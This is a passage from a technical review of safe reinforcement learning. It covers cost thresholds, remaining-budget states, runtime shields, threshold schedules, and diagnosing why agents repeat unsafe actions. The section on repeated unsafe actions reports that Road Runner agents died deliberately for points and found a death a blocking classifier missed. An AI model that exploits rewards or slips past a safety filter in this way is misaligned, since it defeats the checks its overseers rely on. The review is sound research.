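| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.33 / 0.79 | 1.6 / 0.68 | 48 / 0.98 |
| TRPO-Lag, d = 0 | 11 / 0.81 | −0.49 / 0.78 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 1.3 / 0.33 |
| TRPO-Lag, d = 15 | 6.8 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.64 | −0.18 / 0.82 | 0.0 / 0.00 |
| CPO, d = 0 | 0.96 / 0.99 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −1.3 / 0.86 | −3.8 / 0.99 |
| CPO, d = 15 | 8.3 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| C-TRPO, d = 0 | 0.54 / 0.97 | −1.4 / 0.83 | −2.2 / 0.88 | −18 / 0.97 |
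| C-TRPO, d = 15 | 11 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 1.2 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

With the cost threshold d set to 0, CPO and C-TRPO were mostly safe but accomplished almost nothing. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, but nearly a third of its Point Goal episodes still incurred a cost, and its average cost there was 18. It improves the balance between reward and safety but does not reach its goal of zero cost.

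Wagner and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 15 made the other methods much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving their rewards. But in their own results for Car Circle, the safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO. On the swimmer, almost every episode under the threshold of 15 included some unsafe steps, which that threshold permits. Safe reward counts such episodes as zero, so it does not measure how much the agents gained by using the allowance.

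The safety bias, β, also needs tuning. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly. The same β can give different trade-offs in different versions of the algorithm. On Car Goal at β = 0.75, the standard version had a safe reward of 1.4 and a safe probability of 0.66, while a version with learned critics had 5.9 and 0.40. SB-TRPO does nothing to limit cost during training, because Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting.

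### Telling the agent how much budget remains

A policy whose only input is the agent's current surroundings can't account for the cost already incurred in the episode. Suppose two acceptable paths through a hazardous area cross, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing would exceed the cost limit. The surroundings at the crossing are the same whichever path the robot took to get there, but its next move has to depend on that path.

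Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and falls as the agent incurs cost:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

Here cₜ is the cost of the step and γ_c is the discount factor for cost. The experiments use γ_c = 1. Once z is negative, the method replaces the reward with a fixed penalty at every step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent without a multiplier.

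This changes what d means, because the limit now applies to every episode. If each trip through the yard costs 40, the delivery agent can no longer balance costly trips against zero-cost ones at d = 25, and it has to take the long route every time. In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues set d = 20 because an unconstrained agent averaged that cost. A limit of 20 on the average would have changed little, but a limit on every episode rules out the many episodes above the average. Sauté RL stayed within the limit in all but a few episodes. Its average reward was lower than the Lagrangian agent's, mainly because it put safety ahead of the task in a few episodes.

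Including the remaining budget, z, in the state can also reduce excessive caution. Without z, the agent in a double-pendulum task left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. Removing z made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, where every episode began in nearly the same position.

Since d is now only the starting value of z, one policy can serve several thresholds. Policies trained at d = 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those values, apart from some episodes over the limit. Drawing a new threshold between 5 and 100 for each training episode made the policy more reliable. A designer could use such a policy to compare thresholds without retraining. However, Sauté RL does not address violations during training, and the agent has to exceed the threshold before it learns what the penalty is.

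### A limit for each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the remaining budget into a limit on the next action. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield, or CPSS, computes

limit for this step = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × g

where g is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the estimated cost of the policy's action exceeds the limit, CPSS substitutes a safer action. Total cost then stays within the budget, provided that the cost estimates are accurate and a safe enough alternative always exists.

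The formula works badly when every cost is either 0 or 1. With d = 25, 1,000 steps and g = 1, the first limit is 0.025, so CPSS blocks every unsafe action. If the agent incurs no cost, the limit rises to 0.05 halfway through and to about 1 with 25 steps left, when the agent could take an unsafe action at every remaining step. CPSS therefore needs a graded cost, and Tomashevskiy uses one that rises as a car gets too close to other vehicles.

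In four simulated driving tasks, adding CPSS to a trained agent cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reduction ranged from 84 per cent at intersections to 96 per cent on a racetrack. The comparison agent had no filter, so the experiment does not show how much of this reduction a fixed limit would have achieved without the budget formula. CPSS works on a policy that has already finished training, so it does not reduce the cost incurred during training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, nevertheless describes this kind of protection as necessary, because a constrained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

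Dividing the budget evenly also prevents the agent from spending a large part of it on one worthwhile risk. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead estimates whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely from each state, and removes actions for which the budget is too small. This method learns from stored data without new trials.

### Starting loose and tightening later

A strict limit early in training can stop an agent from ever reaching the goal. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore give CPO a temporary allowance. Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, changes how CPO predicts the cost of a new policy. When an episode has exceeded d, it adds a surcharge to the predicted cost of the transitions that follow:

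surcharge = α(1 − β) / (1 − α) × predicted future cost

In this formula, β is 1 while the episode is within budget and falls towards 0 as the episode goes further over. This β is unrelated to the safety bias in SB-TRPO. If the new policy makes these transitions less likely, the surcharge exaggerates the predicted reduction in cost, and the difference allows the update to increase reward elsewhere. If the new policy makes them more likely, the limit becomes tighter.

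The factor α starts near 1 and falls towards 0 during training. At β = 0.5, the surcharge is 4.5 times the predicted future cost when α = 0.9, 0.5 times when α = 0.5, and about 0.06 times when α = 0.1. The extra budget therefore shrinks to almost nothing, leaving the ordinary CPO constraint.

Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four tasks and reported learning curves. In a task where a simulated drone flies in a circle, return and cost were at first close to an unconstrained agent's, and cost then fell to the limit. The extra budget gave a clearly higher return than plain CPO, with slightly higher cost. In a task with a four-legged robot, they set d close to the unconstrained agent's cost, so the limit barely restricted behavior. ESB-CPO approached the unconstrained return, but some other constrained methods stayed far below it, which suggests that the training algorithm can cause excessive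 caution even when d is high.

Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the agent's progress set the pace. Their algorithm, ACPO, starts with a budget above d and alternates between two stages:

1. It maximises reward while keeping cost within the current budget, and records the return.
2. It minimises cost while keeping the return at that level, and makes the cost it reaches the new budget.

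Suppose the delivery agent drives carelessly and earns 7 at a cost of 35. The second stage can cut the cost to 20 without losing any return, because choosing each route half the time also earns 7. Once the agent can't cut the cost further without losing return, the two stages may settle at the wrong cost. ACPO then moves the budget part of the way towards d. If the cost is above d, ACPO also changes the policy as little as possible to meet the new budget.

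The next table compares ACPO with three methods that kept d at 25 throughout. IPO, the algorithm that ACPO uses within each stage, adds a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit. Each cell gives return, then cost.

| Method | CarGoal1 | CarCircle1 | PointGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 26.50 / 26.90 | 14.01 / 24.30 | 22.41 / 26.72 | 27.08 / 1.12 |
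| IPO | 25.52 / 27.51 | 13.94 / 26.75 | 20.80 / 27.88 | 31.51 / 6.24 |
| PPO-Lag | 20.68 / 21.02 | 13.11 / 151.56 | 23.26 / 33.52 | 24.78 / 91.98 |
| CPO | 19.79 / 27.69 | 13.81 / 35.06 | 17.21 / 26.43 | 32.69 / 12.88 |

Ma and colleagues treat the cost closest to 25 as the best, whether it is above or below. By the usual definition, which requires the cost not to exceed 25, ACPO slightly violated the constraint in both Goal tasks, and only PPO-Lag satisfied it on CarGoal1. ACPO did best on CarCircle1, where it had the highest return and a cost below 25. On PointCircle1 it was too cautious, with a cost of 1.12 and a lower return than CPO, which had a cost of 12.88.

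In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, ACPO's advantage over IPO seems to come from protecting the reward while it cuts cost, rather than from starting with a loose limit. With a limit of 2 on each type of cost, ACPO earned a normalised reward of 0.93. IPO earned 0.85 with a fixed limit and 0.86 with a limit that started loose and tightened at preset times, a difference well within the variation between runs. Under the preset schedule, the agent earned a high reward early but lost much of it as the limit tightened.

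*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) also links tightening to performance, lowering the budget towards the target at a rate that depends on a chosen performance level. A lower level allows faster tightening. All these methods start with a loose budget, so they accept more unsafe steps early in training. Ma and colleagues state that they require safety only once the policy has converged.

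### Starting strict and loosening later

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents Simmer, a method that includes the remaining budget in the state and raises the starting budget during training instead of lowering it. In Safety Gym, the starting budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, once every 200 rounds of training. The researchers had noticed that agents with lower budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suggest that a strict budget quickly teaches an agent which actions are extremely unsafe, and that the agent can then use a larger budget with fewer accidents.

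They compared Simmer with the same PID Lagrangian algorithm at a fixed d of 25. The training cost below is the average per 1,000 steps over all of training.

| Task | Simmer return | Fixed d return | Simmer training cost | Fixed d training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.24 | 26.23 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.36 | 10.50 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| PointPush1 | 10.27 | 10.50 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
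| CarGoal1 | 23.97 | 27.46 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.93 | 1.09 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| CarPush1 | 8.01 | 6.74 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

Simmer cut training cost by 22 to 30 per cent. The return fell noticeably only on CarGoal1, where it was 13 per cent lower. Most of the saving follows from the schedule. Four equally long stages with budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5, which is close to Simmer's actual cost in five of the six tasks. The agents kept roughly to each budget, so the figures do not show that starting with a strict budget made them safer later. The schedule also wasn't the only difference, because Simmer had the remaining budget in its state and, in some tasks, different controller settings.

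This approach makes training slow. At 53,248 steps per round, the agent trained for about 32 million steps before it reached the target of 25, more than three times the total for the simpler robots that Ray and colleagues trained. There was also still an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues see no way to remove without further assumptions about the environment.

They also developed two versions that adjust the budget automatically. One uses a controller that raises the budget when measured cost is below it and lowers it after cost exceeds it. The other learns when to raise, hold or lower the budget. In a pendulum task with a limit on every episode, both reduced the number of episodes over the limit. Sootla and colleagues found that in simple tasks with a limit on average cost, adding the remaining budget to the state could make these adjustments unnecessary.

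### Loose or strict first

The argument for starting with a loose threshold is that an agent can't learn to do a task safely if it never finds out how to do it. The small example in *SB-TRPO* shows how reducing cost early can permanently keep the agent from reaching a high-reward state, and ESB-CPO's gain over CPO fits this explanation. But the test with the four-legged robot gives little support to a preset loose schedule. The early gain lasts only if tightening the threshold preserves what the agent has learned.

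The evidence for starting with a strict threshold is clearer when training cost matters. Over 2,000 episodes of PointGoal1, an unconstrained agent would incur a cost of about 96,000, compared with 50,000 at a threshold of 25 and 20,000 at a threshold of 10. If every unit represents damage to a real machine, a somewhat higher final return is unlikely to justify the extra damage. However, the agent must be able to solve the task within the initial threshold, or it may spend millions of steps learning to stand still.

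No experiment on ESB-CPO, ACPO or Simmer tested both tightening and loosening the cost threshold with the same algorithm, so the choice should depend mainly on where violations will happen. Starting loose and tightening is reasonable in a simulator, while starting strict and loosening is the better default on hardware.

### Picking d and a schedule

1. Define one unit of cost, then convert the acceptable rate of harm into d. If a single unsafe step is unacceptable, set d to zero. If the average could hide a disastrous episode, limit every episode.
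2. Train an unconstrained agent in a simulator and record its cost. If that cost is already below d, the constraint will have no effect.
3. Train at d and at a few other values, much as Gao and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 15 and 25. Plot return against measured cost to see how much reward each unit of safety takes away.
4. If the return at d is poor, try longer training, another algorithm or a loose start before raising d. The PID Lagrangian agent earned 10.50 on PointButton1 at a final cost of about 24, so a limit in the twenties does not rule out useful behaviour on every Button task. Raise d only if the additional harm is acceptable in its own right.
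5. In a simulator, start near the unconstrained cost and tighten when the return reaches a chosen level. On a real machine, start at the lowest budget at which the agent can still do the task, and raise it only after measured cost has stayed within the budget for many episodes.
6. Finish with a long period at the target d, and choose the final policy from that period.

A threshold is probably too strict if several algorithms earn little more than a robot that stands still, but their returns recover when d is raised slightly. Other warning signs are a multiplier that keeps rising and a CPO agent that takes recovery steps for most of its training.

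A threshold d is probably too lax if the multiplier stays at zero and the agent matches the unconstrained return. It may also be too lax if lowering d slightly would cut cost with almost no loss of reward.

If an agent earns a low return at a cost far below d, the threshold is not limiting its return, and raising d would not help. On PointCircle1, ACPO's cost of 1.12 left nearly all of its budget unused, and CPO earned a higher return within the same limit.

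## Finding out why an agent repeats unsafe actions

An agent may return to a hazard because the threshold d permits it, because its network has forgotten the danger, or because its cost critic underestimates the cost there. These causes need different remedies, since lowering d does not stop a network from forgetting, and a memory of past accidents does little to deter an agent that earns more reward by having them.

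### Repetition that the threshold permits

The optimal delivery agent keeps returning to the yard because d = 25 allows it. We can check whether a real agent repeats unsafe actions for the same reason by freezing its policy, running it for many episodes and comparing its average cost with d. For the delivery agent, 400 episodes reduce the typical error in this average to about 1.

If the agent's average cost is within the limit d, retraining with a lower d shows whether the unsafe steps increase return. If cost falls but return doesn't, those steps were useless. A Lagrangian agent has no incentive to avoid useless unsafe steps while its average cost is below d, because λ, the weight on the cost penalty, drops to zero.

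Unsafe actions can also earn an agent more reward, even when the designer meant them as failures. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an example from the video game Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player's character. Agents learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to block fatal actions, but after 16 million frames their agent found a death that the classifier missed, by waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The agent repeated these deaths for the points, so forgetting does not explain them.

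An oscillating multiplier also produces repeated violations, so an average cost above d doesn't by itself point to a faulty network. Stooke and colleagues identify the typical pattern, in which cost and λ oscillate at the same frequency, with λ peaking a quarter of a cycle after cost. If this pattern appears, the designer should tune the multiplier before looking for other causes.

### Forgetting a danger

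When an agent stores its predictions in a table with a separate entry for each state, what it learned about a dangerous state stays unchanged until it returns to that state. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update that improves its predictions for common states can worsen its predictions for rare ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

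*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how an agent that learns to avoid a danger can later forget it. Once the agent avoids the danger, it produces no new examples of it, and newer transitions gradually push the old examples out of the replay buffer. Nothing then prevents the policy from drifting back to the unsafe actions.

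A larger buffer only delays this. Suppose an agent has 100 fatal accidents in its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards. A buffer that holds the latest 100,000 transitions contains no accidents after step 110,000. A buffer that keeps everything still has all 100 after ten million steps, but they make up one in 100,000 transitions, so with batches of 64 the network trains on an accident about once every 1,560 updates.

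Lipton and colleagues designed a task called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. Each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward of s. Going past either end is fatal. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

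They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the return of each action so that the agent can choose the best one. The DQN quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge. With further training, it began to move right in every state, and the player started dying again.

These deaths did not bring the agent more reward. A player who always moves right from the middle of the hill dies after about 50 turns with a total reward of about 37. A player who stays near 0.9 earns that much every 42 turns and survives. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward, which increases all the way to the edge. When the training data contain almost no falls, nearly all of the data suggest that higher is better. The DQN also failed at a constant rate in a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

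However, scarce examples may not be the whole explanation. When Lipton and colleagues sampled the fatal states more often, the DQN did no better. They had more success with a separate network that recognised the states leading up to a catastrophe. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. Starting more episodes from situations that had led to a crash made it navigate more cautiously but did not raise its average reward.

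### The learning-rate test

Saunders and colleagues tested for forgetting more directly in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. One agent received a penalty for this that was larger than any score it could earn in a game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. It still caused them at a low rate.

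To find out why, Saunders and colleagues studied a second agent and counted the catastrophic actions it attempted, which a classifier blocked. This agent used A3C, which chooses actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and learns from recent play without a replay buffer. The agent might have kept attempting catastrophic actions because it occasionally chose them by chance, or because its network kept losing what it had learned. To test these explanations, they removed the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

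| Choice of action | Learning continues | Learning rate set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone raised the rate more than sixfold. The rate fell only when the learning rate was set to zero, which stops the network from changing. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten as learning continued.

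Freezing the network removed three quarters of the attempts, even with random choices, so continued learning caused most of them. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the results strongly suggest forgetting, but the test does not show why continued learning had this effect. Missing examples could be the cause, but so could large or noisy updates to a network that still had plenty of examples. The result also depends on when the network is frozen, because a snapshot taken when the probability was 0.3 would have remained dangerous.

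Both experiments are early evidence from older algorithms, and neither involved a cost threshold, but later work supports the general mechanism. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that learning about one part of a game can damage what a network has learned about another, so forgetting does not require a new task. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed tasks in a simulated parking experiment and found that soft actor-critic kept its earlier skills as long as enough old samples remained in its replay buffer.

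In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an agent that reaches its cost limit, d, is less likely to run out of unsafe examples to learn from. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the average cost is 25 per 1,000 steps, a batch of 30,000 steps contains about 750 unsafe steps. Forgetting is a more plausible cause of repeated unsafe actions when d is close to zero, or when one kind of danger is much rarer than the others.

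To test whether an agent repeats unsafe actions because of forgetting, a designer can save some unsafe states and actions early in training and keep them out of the training data. At regular intervals, the designer records the predicted cost of these actions and the probability that the policy would choose them. If the predicted cost falls after the agent stops visiting these states, and the unsafe actions then become likely again, the network has probably forgotten that they are unsafe.

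A lower prediction does not by itself show that the cost critic is wrong, because the critic predicts cost under the current policy. A robot that has learned to brake will incur less cost from a state that used to lead to a collision. In a simulator, the designer can check the prediction by running the current policy from the saved states and measuring the cost.

### Why a cost critic can predict too little

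Errors in a cost critic can make an agent underestimate the cost of the action it chooses, even if they average out to zero for each action. Suppose two actions each truly cost 10, and each estimate is wrong by +2 or −2 with equal chance. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are (8, 8), (8, 12), (12, 8) and (12, 12). If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 in three cases and 12 in one, so it averages 9 instead of 10. With ten such actions, the average is almost exactly 8.

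In general, if ε is noise with an average of zero,

E[ minₐ (Q_C(s, a) + ε) ] ≤ minₐ Q_C(s, a)

where Q_C(s, a) is the true future cost of action a in state s. Gao and colleagues apply this to Q-learning, the method behind the DQN. When an agent that learns cost in this way exceeds its threshold, it updates its estimate with

Q_C(s, a) ← Q_C(s, a) + α[ c + γ minₐ′ Q_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a) ]

where α is the step size, c is the cost just incurred and s′ is the next state. The minimum tends to select an estimate that is too low, and the update passes this error back to the state before.

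Small errors can therefore add up. If taking the minimum lowers the estimate by an average of 0.025 at every step and γ = 0.99, the total bias approaches 0.99 × 0.025 / 0.01, or about 2.5. That is about the entire discounted cost of a policy at the usual limit of 25, so the critic could predict almost no cost for that policy.

Gao and colleagues extend the argument to deterministic policy gradients, in which the policy gives one action per state and each update moves that action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. They compare a small update based on the critic with one based on the true cost. The first update reaches the action with the lower predicted cost, and the second reaches the action with the lower true cost. If the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the second action, it must underestimate the cost of the first. The derivation depends on this condition,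 which an unbiased critic would meet.

### The measurements in CPO and PID Lagrangian

To look for this bias in practice, Gao and colleagues trained agents with CPO and PID Lagrangian in several environments. They compared the cost critic's predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low for both algorithms during training.

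The derivation does not explain this result, because neither algorithm trains its critic on a minimum over predicted costs. Both fit the critic to the costs in episodes collected with the current policy, and an average over sampled costs has no built-in tendency to be too low. The claim that these two algorithms underestimate costs therefore depends on the measurement.

A critic may also underestimate cost because it learns slowly while the policy's cost is rising, for instance when a robot learns to move faster, or because rare but large costs are absent from most batches. Gao and colleagues gave PID Lagrangian two cost critics and used the higher prediction. This reduced the bias on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, but two critics that both learn too slowly would give the same result.

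It is also unclear how much of the violation this bias causes. In PID Lagrangian, λ responds to the cost of completed episodes, so it still responds to a violation when the critic's prediction is too low. CPO, by Achiam and colleagues, likewise uses the critic only to predict changes from the measured average cost. If the critic underestimates cost by the same amount in every state, the ranking of actions by cost doesn't change. The bias is harmful when the critic underestimates cost more in dangerous states than in safe ones, because it then underestimates how much cost the agent adds by entering a dangerous state.

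### Stronger evidence from off-policy training

Underestimated cost is a more likely explanation when the algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it trains on old transitions from a replay buffer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* that cost estimates are less accurate in this case because the data come from policies other than the one the critic has to evaluate.

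In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias in SAC-Lag on two example tasks by comparing the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost over 100 episodes. The predictions were far too low, and the agent violated its constraint.

In this kind of training, the cost critic's prediction also determines λ. Suppose the discounted threshold is 2.5, the true cost is 3 and the critic predicts 2. The algorithm then lowers λ when it should raise it. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic can have larger errors and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. The cost critic's prediction has to be accurate enough to compare with a fixed number.

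Wu and colleagues then trained several cost critics from different starting weights and used the average prediction plus twice the standard deviation as the cost estimate. This raised the estimates above the true cost and reduced violations. That result is better evidence that low estimates cause violations than finding the two together. But the new estimate also penalises actions on which the critics disagree, so part of the improvement may have come from avoiding unfamiliar actions. Wu and colleagues warn that this conservatism can limit reward, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same trade-off for agents that learn only from stored data.

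*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested off-policy agents on five navigation tasks, with d = 10 and ten training runs per method. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the agents violated the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Changing how the agent explored made little difference on the navigation tasks examined. The paper therefore identifies underestimation, rather than exploration, as the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

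The timing suggests that lack of data contributes to the bias, since a critic trained on few examples of costs is unlikely to predict them. The proposed method's error moved towards zero with training, while the methods it was compared with became too cautious or unstable. A designer should therefore measure the bias at several points in training, because a correction that helps early on may later cause excessive caution.

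### A diagnostic procedure

1. Freeze the current policy and run it for several hundred episodes. If its average cost is clearly at or below d, the threshold permits the repetition. Lower d if the harm is unacceptable, or retrain at a lower d to see whether the unsafe steps earn any reward.
2. If the cost is above d, plot it together with λ over the course of training. If both swing regularly and λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind, tune the multiplier first.
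3. Freeze several policies from late in training and test each one. If some are safe and others are not, while λ is steady, continued learning is probably undoing what the agent learned. A single frozen policy could be misleading.
4. Run the current policy many times from states it often visits and from the unsafe states saved earlier. Compare the average discounted cost with the critic's predictions. If predictions are too low in both groups, suspect underestimation bias. If they are accurate for common states but have become too low for the saved ones, suspect forgetting. On a real machine, use recorded episodes of the current policy instead of restarting it in dangerous states.
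5. Test the diagnosis by changing one thing. For suspected forgetting, put the saved unsafe transitions back into the training batches. For suspected underestimation, train two cost critics and use the higher prediction. Repeat the comparison over several training runs, and check that the return has not collapsed.

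## Storing unsafe experiences and replaying them in training

A designer can counter forgetting by storing unsafe examples separately and training on them throughout learning. These methods differ in what they store and which network they train with the stored data.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues introduced such a method, intrinsic fear, in 2016 and published its final version in 2018. It adds a second network, the fear model F, to a DQN. F takes a state and estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The designer sets the number of steps, called the fear radius. The designer must also be able to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but doesn't need to know which states lead to one.

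Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts as usual, and the algorithm stores every transition in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the states within the fear radius to a danger buffer and the earlier states to a safe buffer.
3. After every turn, it trains F on a batch that is half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0.
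4. It trains the DQN on a batch from the ordinary buffer, moving the prediction for each action towards

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Here λ is the fear factor, a constant the designer chooses, not the Lagrange multiplier. Training was more stable when λ rose gradually from zero to its full value.

Balanced sampling keeps old accidents in training as newer data accumulates. In the earlier example of 100 accidents in ten million steps, the network trained on any of the accidents only about once every 1,560 updates. With a fear radius of 5, those accidents put about 500 states in the danger buffer. Each batch of 64 includes 32 states from that buffer, so F trains on each danger state about once every 16 updates, however old it is.

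The equal split also distorts F's output. Suppose danger states are 1 per cent of all stored states, and one kind of state makes up the same share of each buffer. Only one visit in 100 to such a state came shortly before a catastrophe, but F trains on equal numbers of both labels and learns to output 0.5 for it. F can therefore rank states by danger but still greatly overstate the risk of states that are nearly always safe.

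### The fear radius in practice

On Adventure Seeker, where the ordinary DQN learned to avoid the edge but later forgot to, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The penalty was very large for this task, since the player earns at most 1 per turn.

Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, needed a wider radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, F signaled danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Penalizing states where failure is unavoidable does little to help a DQN choose between actions. In the better runs, F often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate values gave the DQN more to learn from. With a radius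 of 20, intrinsic fear far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

They also tested three Atari games, treating each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. The chicken scores only when it gets across, so a penalty near cars gives the agent something to learn from much sooner. The gain probably comes from this and has little to do with forgetting.

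In Seaquest, a submarine game, reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to earn more reward by losing lives. The penalty is small enough to allow this. At λ = 0.5, five danger states and the death itself subtract at most 3 from the reward, so even if F recognizes the danger perfectly, an agent that gains more than 3 by taking the risk still ends up with more reward.

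### How much reward fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the reward lost to the penalty. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that F is positive only in danger states. If the best policy without the penalty spends at most a share ε of its time in those states, the best policy with the penalty loses at most λε of average reward per step.

The proof uses the fact that the penalty subtracts at most λ from the original best policy's reward on each visit to a danger state, so it lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty does at least as well with the penalty included, and removing the penalty can only raise its reward.

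| Fear factor λ | Share of time in danger ε | Largest possible loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 40 | 0.125 | 5 |

When ε = 0.01, the guarantee is strong for λ = 0.5, the Atari setting, but at λ = 40 it allows a loss of 40 per cent of the highest possible reward.

The last two rows show what happens when the best policy uses its cost budget. At d = 25, the agent may take 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If these occur separately, each preceded by five danger states, the agent spends 125 steps in danger states and ε is 0.125. The bound at λ = 40 is then 5, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1 per step. With a radius of 20, ε rises to 0.5, and even λ = 0.5 allows a loss of 0.25 per step.

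These are upper limits on the actual loss. But like any fixed penalty on cost, a fixed fear penalty can't make the delivery agent choose the best mixture of routes at d = 25. For constrained agents, Gao and colleagues instead use remembered unsafe states to raise the estimated cost.

A second theorem shows that the extra loss from errors in F shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. However, it assumes that these examples come from the states the policy visits, and balanced sampling violates this assumption by design.

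### A safety critic with its own store of failures

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses separate safe and unsafe buffers to keep a simulated four-legged robot from falling. A fall often begins several steps earlier, for example when a foot scuffs the ground. The safety critic therefore predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps, where H has the same role as the fear radius.

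The algorithm labels a state unsafe if a failure follows within H steps. It gives an unsafe state n steps before the failure a weight of 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 at five steps and 0.28 at 25, because it is less certain that an earlier state led to the failure. Only 20 per cent of each training batch comes from the safe buffer, so that the critic doesn't forget earlier kinds of failure.

Five networks make the prediction, and the algorithm averages the most pessimistic 40 per cent of their outputs. An action shield then uses this estimate to correct the policy:

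1. The policy proposes an action, and the critic predicts the action's effect on safety.
2. If predicted safety would fall faster than a set rate, the shield computes how a change in the action would affect it.
3. The shield makes the smallest change that should keep the fall within that rate. It makes a slightly smaller change when the five networks disagree.
4. During training, an extra loss term moves the policy towards the corrected actions, so that the shield has to intervene less often.

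Intrinsic fear lets the agent enter a dangerous state if the reward is high enough. The shield is meant to prevent this whatever the reward, and it has no cost threshold d that would allow some falls.

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on both flat and uneven ground with sudden pushes and random errors in its actions. An ordinary PPO agent's success rate fell sharply even when action errors were infrequent. The shielded robot still completed a large share of its episodes and outperformed one with an existing type of learned shield that looks only one step ahead.

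They also compared the critic with a fall predictor called SafeFall, in tests with pushes.

| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed failures | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning | Flat | 30.0 | 12.1 |
| Steps of warning | Uneven | 24.8 | 16.8 |

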